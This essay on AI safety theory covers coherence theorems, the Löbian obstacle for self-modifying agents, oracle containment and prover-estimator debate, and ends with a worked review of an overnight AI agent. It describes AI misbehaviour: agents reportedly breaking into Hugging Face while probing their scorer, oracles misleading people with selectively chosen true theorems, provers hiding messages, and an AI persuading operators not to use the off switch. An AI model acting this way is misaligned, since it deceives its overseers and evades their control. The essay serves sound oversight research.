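- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
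- **Transitivity:** if it ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, it ranks p at least as high as r.
- **Continuity:** if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.
- **Independence:** if p is better than q, then a chance of p is better than the same chance of q when everything else stays the same.

Any such agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The proof constructs the function by giving the best outcome 1 and the worst 0. For every other outcome, it finds the gamble between the best and worst that the agent likes equally well, and uses that gamble's probability of the best outcome as the utility. Suppose someone likes Paris best and a remote village least, and is indifferent between Rome and a 70% chance of Paris with the village otherwise. Rome then has utility 0.7. An even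 chance of Rome or the village has expected utility 0.35, so this person prefers it to a 30% chance of Paris with the village otherwise, which has expected utility 0.3.

Julian Parsert and Cezary Kaliszyk formalized the theorem in Isabelle in 2018, and Li published a version in Lean in 2025. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) reports formal proofs of harder theorems about when an overall utility is the sum of separate parts.

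Li's version has a fault that no kernel could catch. As printed, its continuity axiom applies even when q is exactly as good as p. Suppose an agent prefers a car to a bicycle, and let p and q both be the car and r the bicycle. The axiom then requires some gamble between the car and the bicycle to be better than a guaranteed car. Independence implies that every such gamble is worse, because it replaces part of the chance of a car with a chance of a bicycle. No agent that prefers anything to anything else can therefore satisfy both axioms.

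Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies Li's axioms, and a utility function that is 0 everywhere represents its preferences. The theorem is true, but it does not apply to an agent that prefers one lottery to another. Requiring p to be strictly better than q, and q strictly better than r, repairs the faulty axiom. An auditor who looked for one example that meets the hypotheses might have found the indifferent agent and accepted the axioms.

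Li's prose also contains a slip that Lean could not catch. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the preferences. Li gives 5, 3.5 and 1 as such a rescaling of 1, 0.7 and 0, but the middle value should be 4 × 0.7 + 1 = 3.8.

These faults are easy to repair, and nobody doubts the original theorem. It is much harder to show that a real AI system will satisfy its axioms. Li's text describes a proof that reward models, which learn from people's choices, have complete and transitive preferences under certain conditions, but in the printed code this claim is an axiom. The axiom is also inconsistent, because the code allows a model whose preference relation covers a single pair of lotteries. Such a model can fit a data set containing only that pair, although its preferences are incomplete.

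### Will advanced AI satisfy the axioms?

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues that avoiding waste requires consistent preferences. A traveller who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Francisco to San Jose, and San Jose to Berkeley will pay for three taxi rides and end up back at the start. The argument doesn't determine which city is best. Yudkowsky presents it as one instance of a large family of "coherence theorems".

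By 2023, AI safety researchers had been citing coherence theorems for about fifteen years. That year the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied with *There are no coherence theorems*. Such theorems are usually said to show that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect and better in none. Thornley argues that no theorem shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, assumes its axioms, and dominated strategies don't appear in it.

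Completeness is the most vulnerable axiom. Suppose an AI prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, and has no preference between B and either of them. This differs from indifference, because an AI that valued B exactly as much as A would prefer B to A−. No utility function fits these preferences, because B's utility would have to equal both A's and A−'s.

A trader might try to exploit this AI by offering B in exchange for A, and then A− in exchange for B. If the AI accepts both trades, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. But it can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it refuses A− and keeps B, so the trader gains nothing even though the AI's preferences are still incomplete.

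Some critics reply that Thornley's definition is too narrow. They read Yudkowsky as meaning that, for various kinds of waste, an agent that avoids the waste has a matching kind of consistency. Theorems of that sort exist, and the taxi example illustrates one, but people have to decide which behaviour counts as waste before they can state such a theorem.

Others think the debate focuses too much on von Neumann and Morgenstern. They point to the complete class theorem from statistics. Roughly, it states that any decision rule not dominated by another acts as if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. But the usual form of the theorem already assumes that a single number measures each outcome, so it can't justify completeness. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought the post was wrong and said Thornley would have to argue more convincingly against completeness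 and against other ways of exploiting an agent without it.

Thornley's example undermines the theorem as people usually quote it, but it doesn't show that advanced AI will have gaps in its preferences. Training might remove them, or the AI might decide that it would do better without them. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends the weaker claim in its title against critics such as Rohin Shah. That force may be weak, or other forces may oppose it, so its strength in real training is an empirical question.

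The conclusion that a system maximizes a utility function can also be empty. If an "outcome" is a complete history of the universe, any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes the function that gives 1 to the history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. The conclusion becomes informative only when people restrict outcomes to something narrower, such as amounts of money, or specify what the system would do in other circumstances.

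The choice of axioms also affects which AI designs seem possible. Thornley has since proposed training agents with deliberate gaps in their preferences, so that they don't care when people shut them down. An oracle that assumed complete preferences might persuade its readers that such agents are impossible. To accept its argument, readers would have to believe that competitive pressure or training will give advanced AI complete preferences over the things people care about.

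### Trusting a successor

An AI that rewrites itself or builds a better AI needs some assurance that the new system will keep its goals. An agent that can approve successors of its own kind indefinitely is called a tiling agent, after tiles that repeat across a floor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proofs, and found that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, is an obstacle to building tiling agents this way.

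Let T be a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves "□P implies P", then T proves P. T can therefore prove "□P implies P" only for statements that it proves anyway, even though the implication means only that P is true if T proves it.

Löb's theorem has a short proof using Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "□P implies P", and add "not P" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove P, and therefore that adding "not P" to T can't cause a contradiction. It thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since "not P" contradicts T, T proves P.

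Now suppose an AI, the parent, takes an action only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It considers building a faster child that follows the same rule. To approve the child, it needs to show that whatever the child does will be safe. It can reason as follows:

1. If the child takes action b, the child has found a proof in T that b is safe.
2. Therefore T proves that b is safe.
3. Therefore b is safe.

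The parent can prove the first two steps from the child's source code. The third has the form "□P implies P", where P is "b is safe". By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove the third step in T only for actions that T already proves safe, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle. The parent could find those proofs in advance, one action at a time, but it built the child to find actions and proofs that it couldn't find itself.

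The parent can trust a child that uses a weaker theory. If the parent's theory is T plus the axiom "T is consistent", it can show that if T proves something never happens, then it never happens, which covers many safety claims. But the child has only T, so it can't trust a grandchild that also uses T. For ten generations, the first parent would need ten such axioms, and each generation would lose one. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* connects this to the general problem of how an agent can trust that the agents it creates will keep similar goals.

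A commenter on Nate Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggests that every agent could require its successors to follow the same rule in the same theory, but points out that this would prevent them from improving their logic. In 2025, James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* developed a related idea that he says someone had proposed thirteen years earlier. A program can't prove that every successor it accepts will be safe, but it can prove that each one will have a safety proof, because its own code checks for one. If successors are held to this second standard, the program can approve a copy of itself. People outside the system still have to believe that the proofs are right, and Payor expects the method to be brittle.

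Demski has lost interest in agents that need a proof for every action. He thinks it is enough to show that an agent expects to do at least as well without changing itself, which is a statement about probabilities and avoids the obstacle. He, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport proved a theorem of this kind. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* states it for an agent that uses updateless decision theory, and so chooses a policy for all situations in advance. The agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its probabilities are coherent and it is logically omniscient.

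A logically omniscient agent knows every consequence of what it knows, which no real system does. Assuming logical omniscience removes much of the original problem, which was that the parent needed to trust a child whose actions it could not foresee. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace the assumption with a learning process in which the average error shrinks towards zero. Its result needs either an extra assumption about how the agent's choices in different situations are related, or an agent that keeps exploring its environment, in which case a safety designer would want to know what the agent might try.

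Earlier theorems also depend heavily on their assumptions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that, under certain assumptions, an ideal agent has an optimal policy that never modifies itself. One is that the agent's beliefs and utility functions don't depend on its modifications.

Under some decision theories, an agent has the opposite problem and fails to make a change that would help it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an AI facing a blackmailer who has read its original source code and threatens only systems whose code would lead them to pay. A commitment to refuse can't change what the blackmailer has already read, so an AI that considers only the effects of its choice sees no point in making one and remains a target.

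Some researchers doubt that the Löbian obstacle will matter in practice, because engineers routinely prove facts about programs even though no method can do so for every program. Others reply that a system might modify itself very many times. If it made a billion independent changes, each would need an error rate of about 1 in 100 billion for there to be a 99% chance that none goes wrong, and informal reasoning is unlikely to be that reliable.

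Formal work has succeeded here because it identified exactly which assumption is missing. Trusting a chain of proof-based agents requires accepting that the agents' theory is consistent or, for broader safety claims, that what it proves is true. Mathematicians accept both assumptions about their usual theories, though no theory of this kind can prove either about itself.

### How trained systems behave

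These theorems are about mathematically defined agents. A language model is a large collection of numbers adjusted by training, and whether it resembles any of these agents is an empirical question.

In principle, people could answer some of these questions by proving facts about the numbers. Jason Gross, who works on such proofs, explains in AXRP's *40* (2025), a podcast interview, that the biggest difficulty is randomness. A trained network contains a lot of small noise that more or less averages out to zero. Suppose 10,000 terms are each 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total will almost always lie between −4 and 4. A proof that uses only the size of each term can't rule out a total of 100, while a proof that uses the exact terms may be very long and would also have to cover every input.

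People therefore rely mostly on testing, which may measure the wrong thing. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems kept the versions with the best benchmark scores, on the assumption that these would lead to the best later versions. The researchers found that they did not always do so.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a more serious example of AI agents behaving in ways their developers didn't want. *Perhaps it is more important to trust the people* quotes OpenAI's description of the agents' actions as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". An independent investigation by the research organisation METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the program that scored them worked. OpenAI says a monitor it has since deployed would have alerted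 its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI could not have predicted from decision theory that these particular models would behave this way. A proof about an ideal agent could not have reassured it either, without evidence that the models were such agents. Someone who relies on a theorem about a trained system has to believe that the system will behave in new circumstances as it did in tests, and more observations can strengthen or weaken that belief.

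### Whether the conditions are enough

Suppose a design comes with proofs that it obeys its off switch, stays within its budget and never sends data outside an approved network. Someone still has to judge whether a system that meets these conditions is safe.

One could define `Safe` as meeting the three conditions, but then the theorem "if the design meets the conditions, it is safe" is true by definition and useless. With any other definition, the theorem might be informative, but somebody has to argue that the definition is right. However many definitions people add, somebody still has to judge whether the formal conditions match the ordinary meaning of "safe".

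People can refute that judgement with a counterexample. An AI could meet all three conditions and still persuade its operators never to press the switch. They could add a fourth condition to rule this out, but failing to think of another counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. A program can often recognise a software failure, but here people have to recognise the bad case themselves, and the AI may be better than they are at arguing that it isn't so bad.

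### Four kinds of resistance

These parts differ in how much a reader depends on being persuaded. The table ranks them from least to most dependent.

| Kind of resistance | Parts of the theory | What could settle a doubt, apart from a persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|
| Limited by theorem | Trusting a successor that reasons in the same theory | A proof that relies on one explicit assumption about the theory |
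| Empirical | Whether advanced AI will satisfy the axioms of choice; how a trained system behaves in new circumstances | Experiments and observation |
| Not yet formalized | Tying words to an AI's changing concepts; self-trust for agents with limited computing power | Definitions and theorems, if somebody finds them |
| Formalizable only by stipulation | What is valuable; which axioms an AI ought to satisfy; whether a set of conditions is enough for safety | Examples can show that a definition is wrong, but no proof can show that it is right |

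The theorem-limited part ranks first because logicians know exactly what is missing and have studied it for decades. That is better than a long informal argument in which anything might be missing. The empirical parts come next because people can design experiments without the oracle's help, although a deceptive system may behave well during the tests.

Readers have only prose for now on the parts that nobody has formalized. The researchers with the oracle could reasonably refuse an argument about ontology until it comes with definitions. That wouldn't protect them from a bad definition of what is valuable, because they could check every proof in a complete formal theory and still build the wrong thing.

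The parts that resist formalization may change. A good theory of concepts might show how to translate "harm" into any new model, or it might yield several equally good translations. In the second case, people would have to choose one, so ontology identification would be partly a matter of stipulation.

### The case that these parts are only unfinished

Optimists can point out that very few people have worked on these problems. In 2024 Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier work on tiling who was still pursuing it. He also listed several open problems that could be approached as ordinary mathematics, and thought that some would be solved quickly. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes his current project, which uses two learning processes, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI. The aim is to find out when the first should trust the second.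 This makes a vague question about trusting AI precise enough that a theorem could answer it.

Proofs also take much less work to produce than they used to. A researcher with a new definition of corrigibility can have an AI prover look for consequences and counterexamples within hours, so bad definitions should be discovered sooner. For example, if someone had asked a prover whether any agent could satisfy Li's continuity axiom and still prefer a car to a bicycle, it would probably have found the contradiction at once.

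The best precedent for formalizing an idea like "safe" is the idea of a computable function, which was just as informal in the early 1930s. Then Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others proposed definitions based on quite different ideas, and mathematicians proved that they all define the same functions. Almost nobody doubts that these definitions capture what people had meant by "computable", though no proof can show that they do.

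"Human values" might eventually be formalized as computability was, when Church and Turing separately reached definitions that proved equivalent, but there is little sign of this yet. Nobody has shown that coherent extrapolated volition and assistance games would recommend the same actions. They probably wouldn't, since coherent extrapolated volition depends on what people would want after a great deal of reflection, and assistance games depend on what people do today. If an oracle wrote three definitions of friendliness and proved them equivalent, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they were right than the agreement between Church's and Turing's definitions, because the oracle's definitions would not have been reached independently.

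## Reviewing the part that stays informal

People who use a theorem to make a decision also rely on premises that no kernel can check. Suppose an oracle recommends a design for an AI agent and supplies a checked proof that the agent's recorded spending never exceeds its budget. Before building the agent, people must accept that the records match the bills, that overspending is the harm they should worry about, and that the agent is worth its remaining risks.

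### Listing the premises

A reviewer can find these premises by working backwards from the decision and asking what could be false even though the theorem is true. Anything that would change the decision goes on the list, marked as one of three kinds:

- A **definition** gives the meaning of a word in the recommendation, such as "stopped". Reviewers can test it on examples.
- An **empirical claim** is about how people or machines behave. Reviewers can test it by measurement, preferably with experiments that the oracle didn't design.
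- A **value judgement** is about which outcomes are good or which risks are acceptable. The people responsible for the decision have to make it themselves, because the oracle's greater knowledge gives it no authority over what they should want.

Many sentences mix these kinds, and the reviewer should split them. "The monitor makes overspending acceptably rare" contains an empirical claim about how often the agent overspends and a value judgement about how often is acceptable. If the two stay together, good evidence for the claim can look like support for the judgement.

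### How true theorems can mislead

An oracle can mislead people without proving anything false. Suppose the researchers care about 20 properties of a design, and the design has only 12 of them. The oracle can prove those 12 and leave out the other eight. A reader who sees 12 checked theorems may well conclude that the design is safe.

The oracle can also choose a convenient definition. Suppose an off switch works within one second 999 times out of 1,000 and takes an hour the other time. If the oracle defines "response time" as the average, which is about 4.6 seconds, it can prove that the response time is under five seconds, even though operators facing an emergency would care about the hour-long delay.

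One way to measure this freedom is to count bits. An oracle that reports one of 1,024 true theorems makes a choice worth 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The kernel doesn't limit this choice, because it would accept a proof of any of them. If people instead fix one statement in advance and allow only the answers "proved" and "not proved", the answer conveys at most one bit. Ten such questions allow ten bits in total, but people have decided what each bit is about. (The answer should arrive at a fixed time, or the oracle could convey more through its delay.)

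Counting bits doesn't measure harm. A single bit can matter enormously if it determines whether people build something dangerous.

### Limiting the answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which must choose its answer from a list that people wrote beforehand. They assume that the oracle is extremely intelligent and that at least one possible message would persuade people to release it. The list must therefore contain only answers that people are confident are harmless. In the strictest version, the oracle can answer only yes or no.

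Several harmless answers can add up to a dangerous one. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can't check the first half until they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend checking and rewarding each answer before asking the next question. A kernel makes this possible for the answer "proved", but it can't confirm "not proved", because the oracle may be withholding a proof.

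Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, is better suited to empirical claims. Occasionally, at random, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system later rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. An oracle that only maximises its reward therefore has nothing to gain by manipulating readers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an ordinary oracle that can choose its wording may make a self-fulfilling prediction.

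Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the predictions. Published predictions stayed inaccurate because they influenced investors. For example, a company that would have made a profit of 6 instead made 7.8 after the network predicted 6.

The researchers could ask such an oracle how many alerts a monitor will record during a month's trial, but not whether a design is safe, because no automatic system could score that answer. The method also depends on the oracle pursuing only its reward, which would be hard to confirm in a trained system. If the oracle has a hidden aim, restricting it to a short list of answers still limits what it can communicate, though the aim may affect which answer it picks.

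### Who should write what

People can reduce the oracle's influence further by dividing the work:

1. The people making the decision write the question, the definitions and the properties they want, before the oracle answers.
2. They also write test cases for each definition, with the correct verdicts, and keep these from the oracle.
3. A separate party writes the formal statements without seeing the oracle's argument.
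4. The oracle searches for proofs but can't change the statements.
5. Reviewers who haven't read the oracle's explanation list the premises and assess them.

Some evidence supports doing the human work first. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when they had to engage with the task before seeing the answer, although this took more effort.

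The researchers may have gone to the oracle because they couldn't write the definitions themselves. In that case, the oracle can propose a definition, and they can try it on their secret test cases. If the definition gives the wrong verdict in 5% of cases, 40 randomly chosen cases have an 87% chance of exposing at least one mistake. The chance is lower if the oracle is deceptive, because it will put the mistakes in cases people are unlikely to test. After each failure, the researchers need new test cases, or the oracle could fit its next definition to the old ones.

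### Prover-estimator debate

Some premises will still depend on long informal arguments. Prover-estimator debate is a way to judge such arguments even when they may be obfuscated, with a flaw that neither side can find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe two AI systems, a prover called Alice and an estimator called Bob:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice gets a small reward if Bob's estimate supports her answer.
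2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and breaks it down in turn.
5. Bob gives probabilities for the new pieces. If they imply a different probability for the subclaim, Alice gains points if she predicted the direction of the change and loses points if she predicted the opposite. Bob's score is always the negative of hers, and the stakes rise with each round.
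6. In the last round, a human judge answers the remaining subclaim, and the protocol scores Bob's probability against that answer.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into four parts in each of five rounds, which produces 1,024 possible final steps. Exactly one is false, and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. In the older kind of debate, Bob had to find that step. Here he can say that the main claim is false and also give every final step a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because Bob is sure that exactly one step is false. Alice can score well only by finding a step where Bob is badly wrong, which she can't do because she doesn't know which step is false.

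Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, she can guarantee herself a certain average score whatever Bob does. They also prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that reduces her average score roughly in proportion to how often her answers are wrong. Bob's strategy needs only moderately more computing power than Alice's, as long as each claim has few subclaims. The bound on the computing power he needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

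Training Alice to maximize her score should therefore lead her to answer nearly all questions correctly, if Bob learns to respond well. The theorem doesn't show that training will find Bob's strategy, and the proof's method for constructing it requires already knowing the right answers. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it can't certify a particular recommendation.

### Arguments that survive small errors

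Stability means that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. A breakdown is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε.

For example, suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, a single mistake overturns the majority, so ρ = 50. A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 1,000.

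An honest prover can therefore lose with a correct but unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is the right way to err, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. They suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for claims that depend on noisy evidence. This is a sensible way to divide an oracle's recommendation, since a kernel can reliably check a long chain of deductions.

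The 2025 version of their main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the new definition. Trying to formalize the original proof would probably have exposed the error too.

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work in Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). But she said it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem, and Irving agreed. People can always avoid being fooled by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated, which also means rejecting honest arguments that look similar. Barnes didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. Irving also acknowledged that the protocol can fail if human judges make systematic mistakes or if Alice, the prover, is more capable than Bob, the estimator. The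 researchers would therefore need a second AI system about as capable as their oracle.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee so that it applies to each question individually. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of 99 papers support her, at least a quarter of the papers she lists must be wrong, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one. Over five rounds, his chance of reaching a false final claim is at least 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 repetitions would give a 99% chance of catching her. That is a lot of questions for human judges, but far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion that checking the whole tree could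 require. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better without making assumptions about the structure of human judgements.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes Bob altogether for computations whose result doesn't change when a few answers are wrong.

Debate also lets AI systems pass on information that nobody asked for. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even honest moves within the rules can do this. In cryptographers' "zero-knowledge" protocols, the checker learns only that a claim is correct. But *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that such protocols can't cover every claim whose checking depends on an outside source, such as a doctor's judgement, unless the source cryptographically signs its answers. These protocols are also designed to protect an honest prover's secrets, so a dishonest prover might still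 hide a message in what it sends. A simpler precaution is to show human judges only the final subclaim and what they need to judge it.

### What the tests have found

In June 2026 Guan and Hou published *When Debate Fails*, which reports what they describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They had small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters debate reading-comprehension questions. Larger language models replaced the human judge.

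The models failed to learn the game. Bob's estimates didn't improve steadily, Alice's average reward stayed near or below zero, and her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can achieve, and say it doesn't refute the protocol. They also list the models' small size as a likely cause. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, so the result is little evidence of whether the protocol would handle them with more capable models.

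Tests of ordinary debate have been more encouraging. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate on code, logic and mathematics gave better results than having a single AI system advise the judge, as long as the judge, a weaker AI model, was capable enough. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment worry that on questions that are hard to verify, training will improve models' persuasiveness faster than their accuracy.

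### Credit that a proof hasn't earned

A checked proof may make people too confident in the informal claims around it. Suppose reviewers think a theorem is 90% likely to be true, and that there is an independent 60% chance that all the premises linking it to a decision hold. The argument then has a 54% chance of being sound. A proof that makes the theorem certain raises this only to 60%. A valid proof is also weak evidence that the oracle is honest, because a deceptive oracle can supply one too.

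No published study seems to have measured whether machine-checked proofs have this effect on readers. The closest evidence comes from Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* In a survey of 200 people, formal verification made participants more willing to use a password manager. In interviews, the researchers showed ten people a password manager with a green icon beside the features described as formally verified. Six correctly identified features that had the icon, but three thought the whole program was verified. The interview sample was tiny, and experts might do better, since most participants had no technical background.

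Expertise doesn't always help, though. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even specialists in knowledge graphs, a way of organizing facts, trusted wrong AI answers too much when they came with helpful-looking diagrams. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, explanations can also make people rely more on an AI system whether or not it is right.

A dispute over cryptographic software shows how much can go unchecked in code described as "verified". The vendor of the libcrux library advertised it as formally verified, with "the highest level of assurance". In *The Verification Facade* (2026), Symbolic Software reports finding sixteen vulnerabilities across six of the vendor's projects, including bugs in unverified code around the verified parts, wrong specifications and unsound axioms. This account comes from a critic, which also reports that the vendor questioned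 its good faith but later adopted its fixes.

Reviewers can protect themselves by assessing the premises before they know whether the theorem has a proof. They write down a probability for each empirical claim and explain any later change. Learning that a proof exists gives them reason to revise their probability for the theorem, but not for a premise the proof assumes.

### A worked review

A fictional laboratory asks its oracle whether an AI agent should run experiments on the laboratory's computers overnight, when nobody is on duty. Beforehand, the staff write down three requirements. The agent must stay within a budget, stop within a minute when told to, and never change other teams' data. The oracle recommends going ahead, and the reviewers mark each line of its answer:

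| Line | Kind | Status | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recorded spending never exceeds £500 a night | Theorem | Proved | The statement passed its audit, and two kernels accepted the proof |
| 2. Every purchase goes through the monitor | Empirical claim | Tested | All 300 test purchases appeared in the log |
| 3. The agent stops within a minute of someone pressing the off switch | Empirical claim | Tested | The slowest of 200 trials took 41 seconds |
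| 4. "Stopped" means that the agent isn't running on the laboratory's computers | Definition | Argued | It ignores a copy running on a rented computer |
| 5. The agent will behave at night as it does by day | Empirical claim | Argued | All the trials took place with staff present |
| 6. The time saved is worth the remaining risk | Value judgement | Argued | The laboratory's director has to decide |

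If purchases escaped the monitor at random, 300 successes would make it unlikely that more than 1% escape. But an agent looking for a way around the monitor wouldn't behave randomly, so the engineers also block every other payment route they can find.

Line 4 fails one of the test cases the staff wrote in advance. They replace the definition with one that includes copies anywhere. Line 3 now covers more than the original trials tested, so those trials are no longer enough to establish it. The engineers have to repeat them while checking for copies elsewhere.

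The oracle's argument for line 5 has 12 steps, all of which must hold. The reviewers think each step is 97% likely to hold, so if the steps are independent, the argument has only a 69% chance of being sound. Asking for a more persuasive version wouldn't help much, so they plan a trial at night instead.

The reviewers then look for what the recommendation left out. It doesn't mention other teams' data, and when they ask for a proof that the agent can't change that data, the answer is "not proved". An engineer finds that the agent's account can edit shared folders and removes the permission. The reviewers also notice that line 3 is useless without someone to press the switch, and that nobody is on duty overnight.

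The director rejects the plan for unattended nights and approves ten nights with an operator present, once the off switch has passed its new trials. If those nights go well, the reviewers can mark line 5 as tested, but only for nights when an operator is there.
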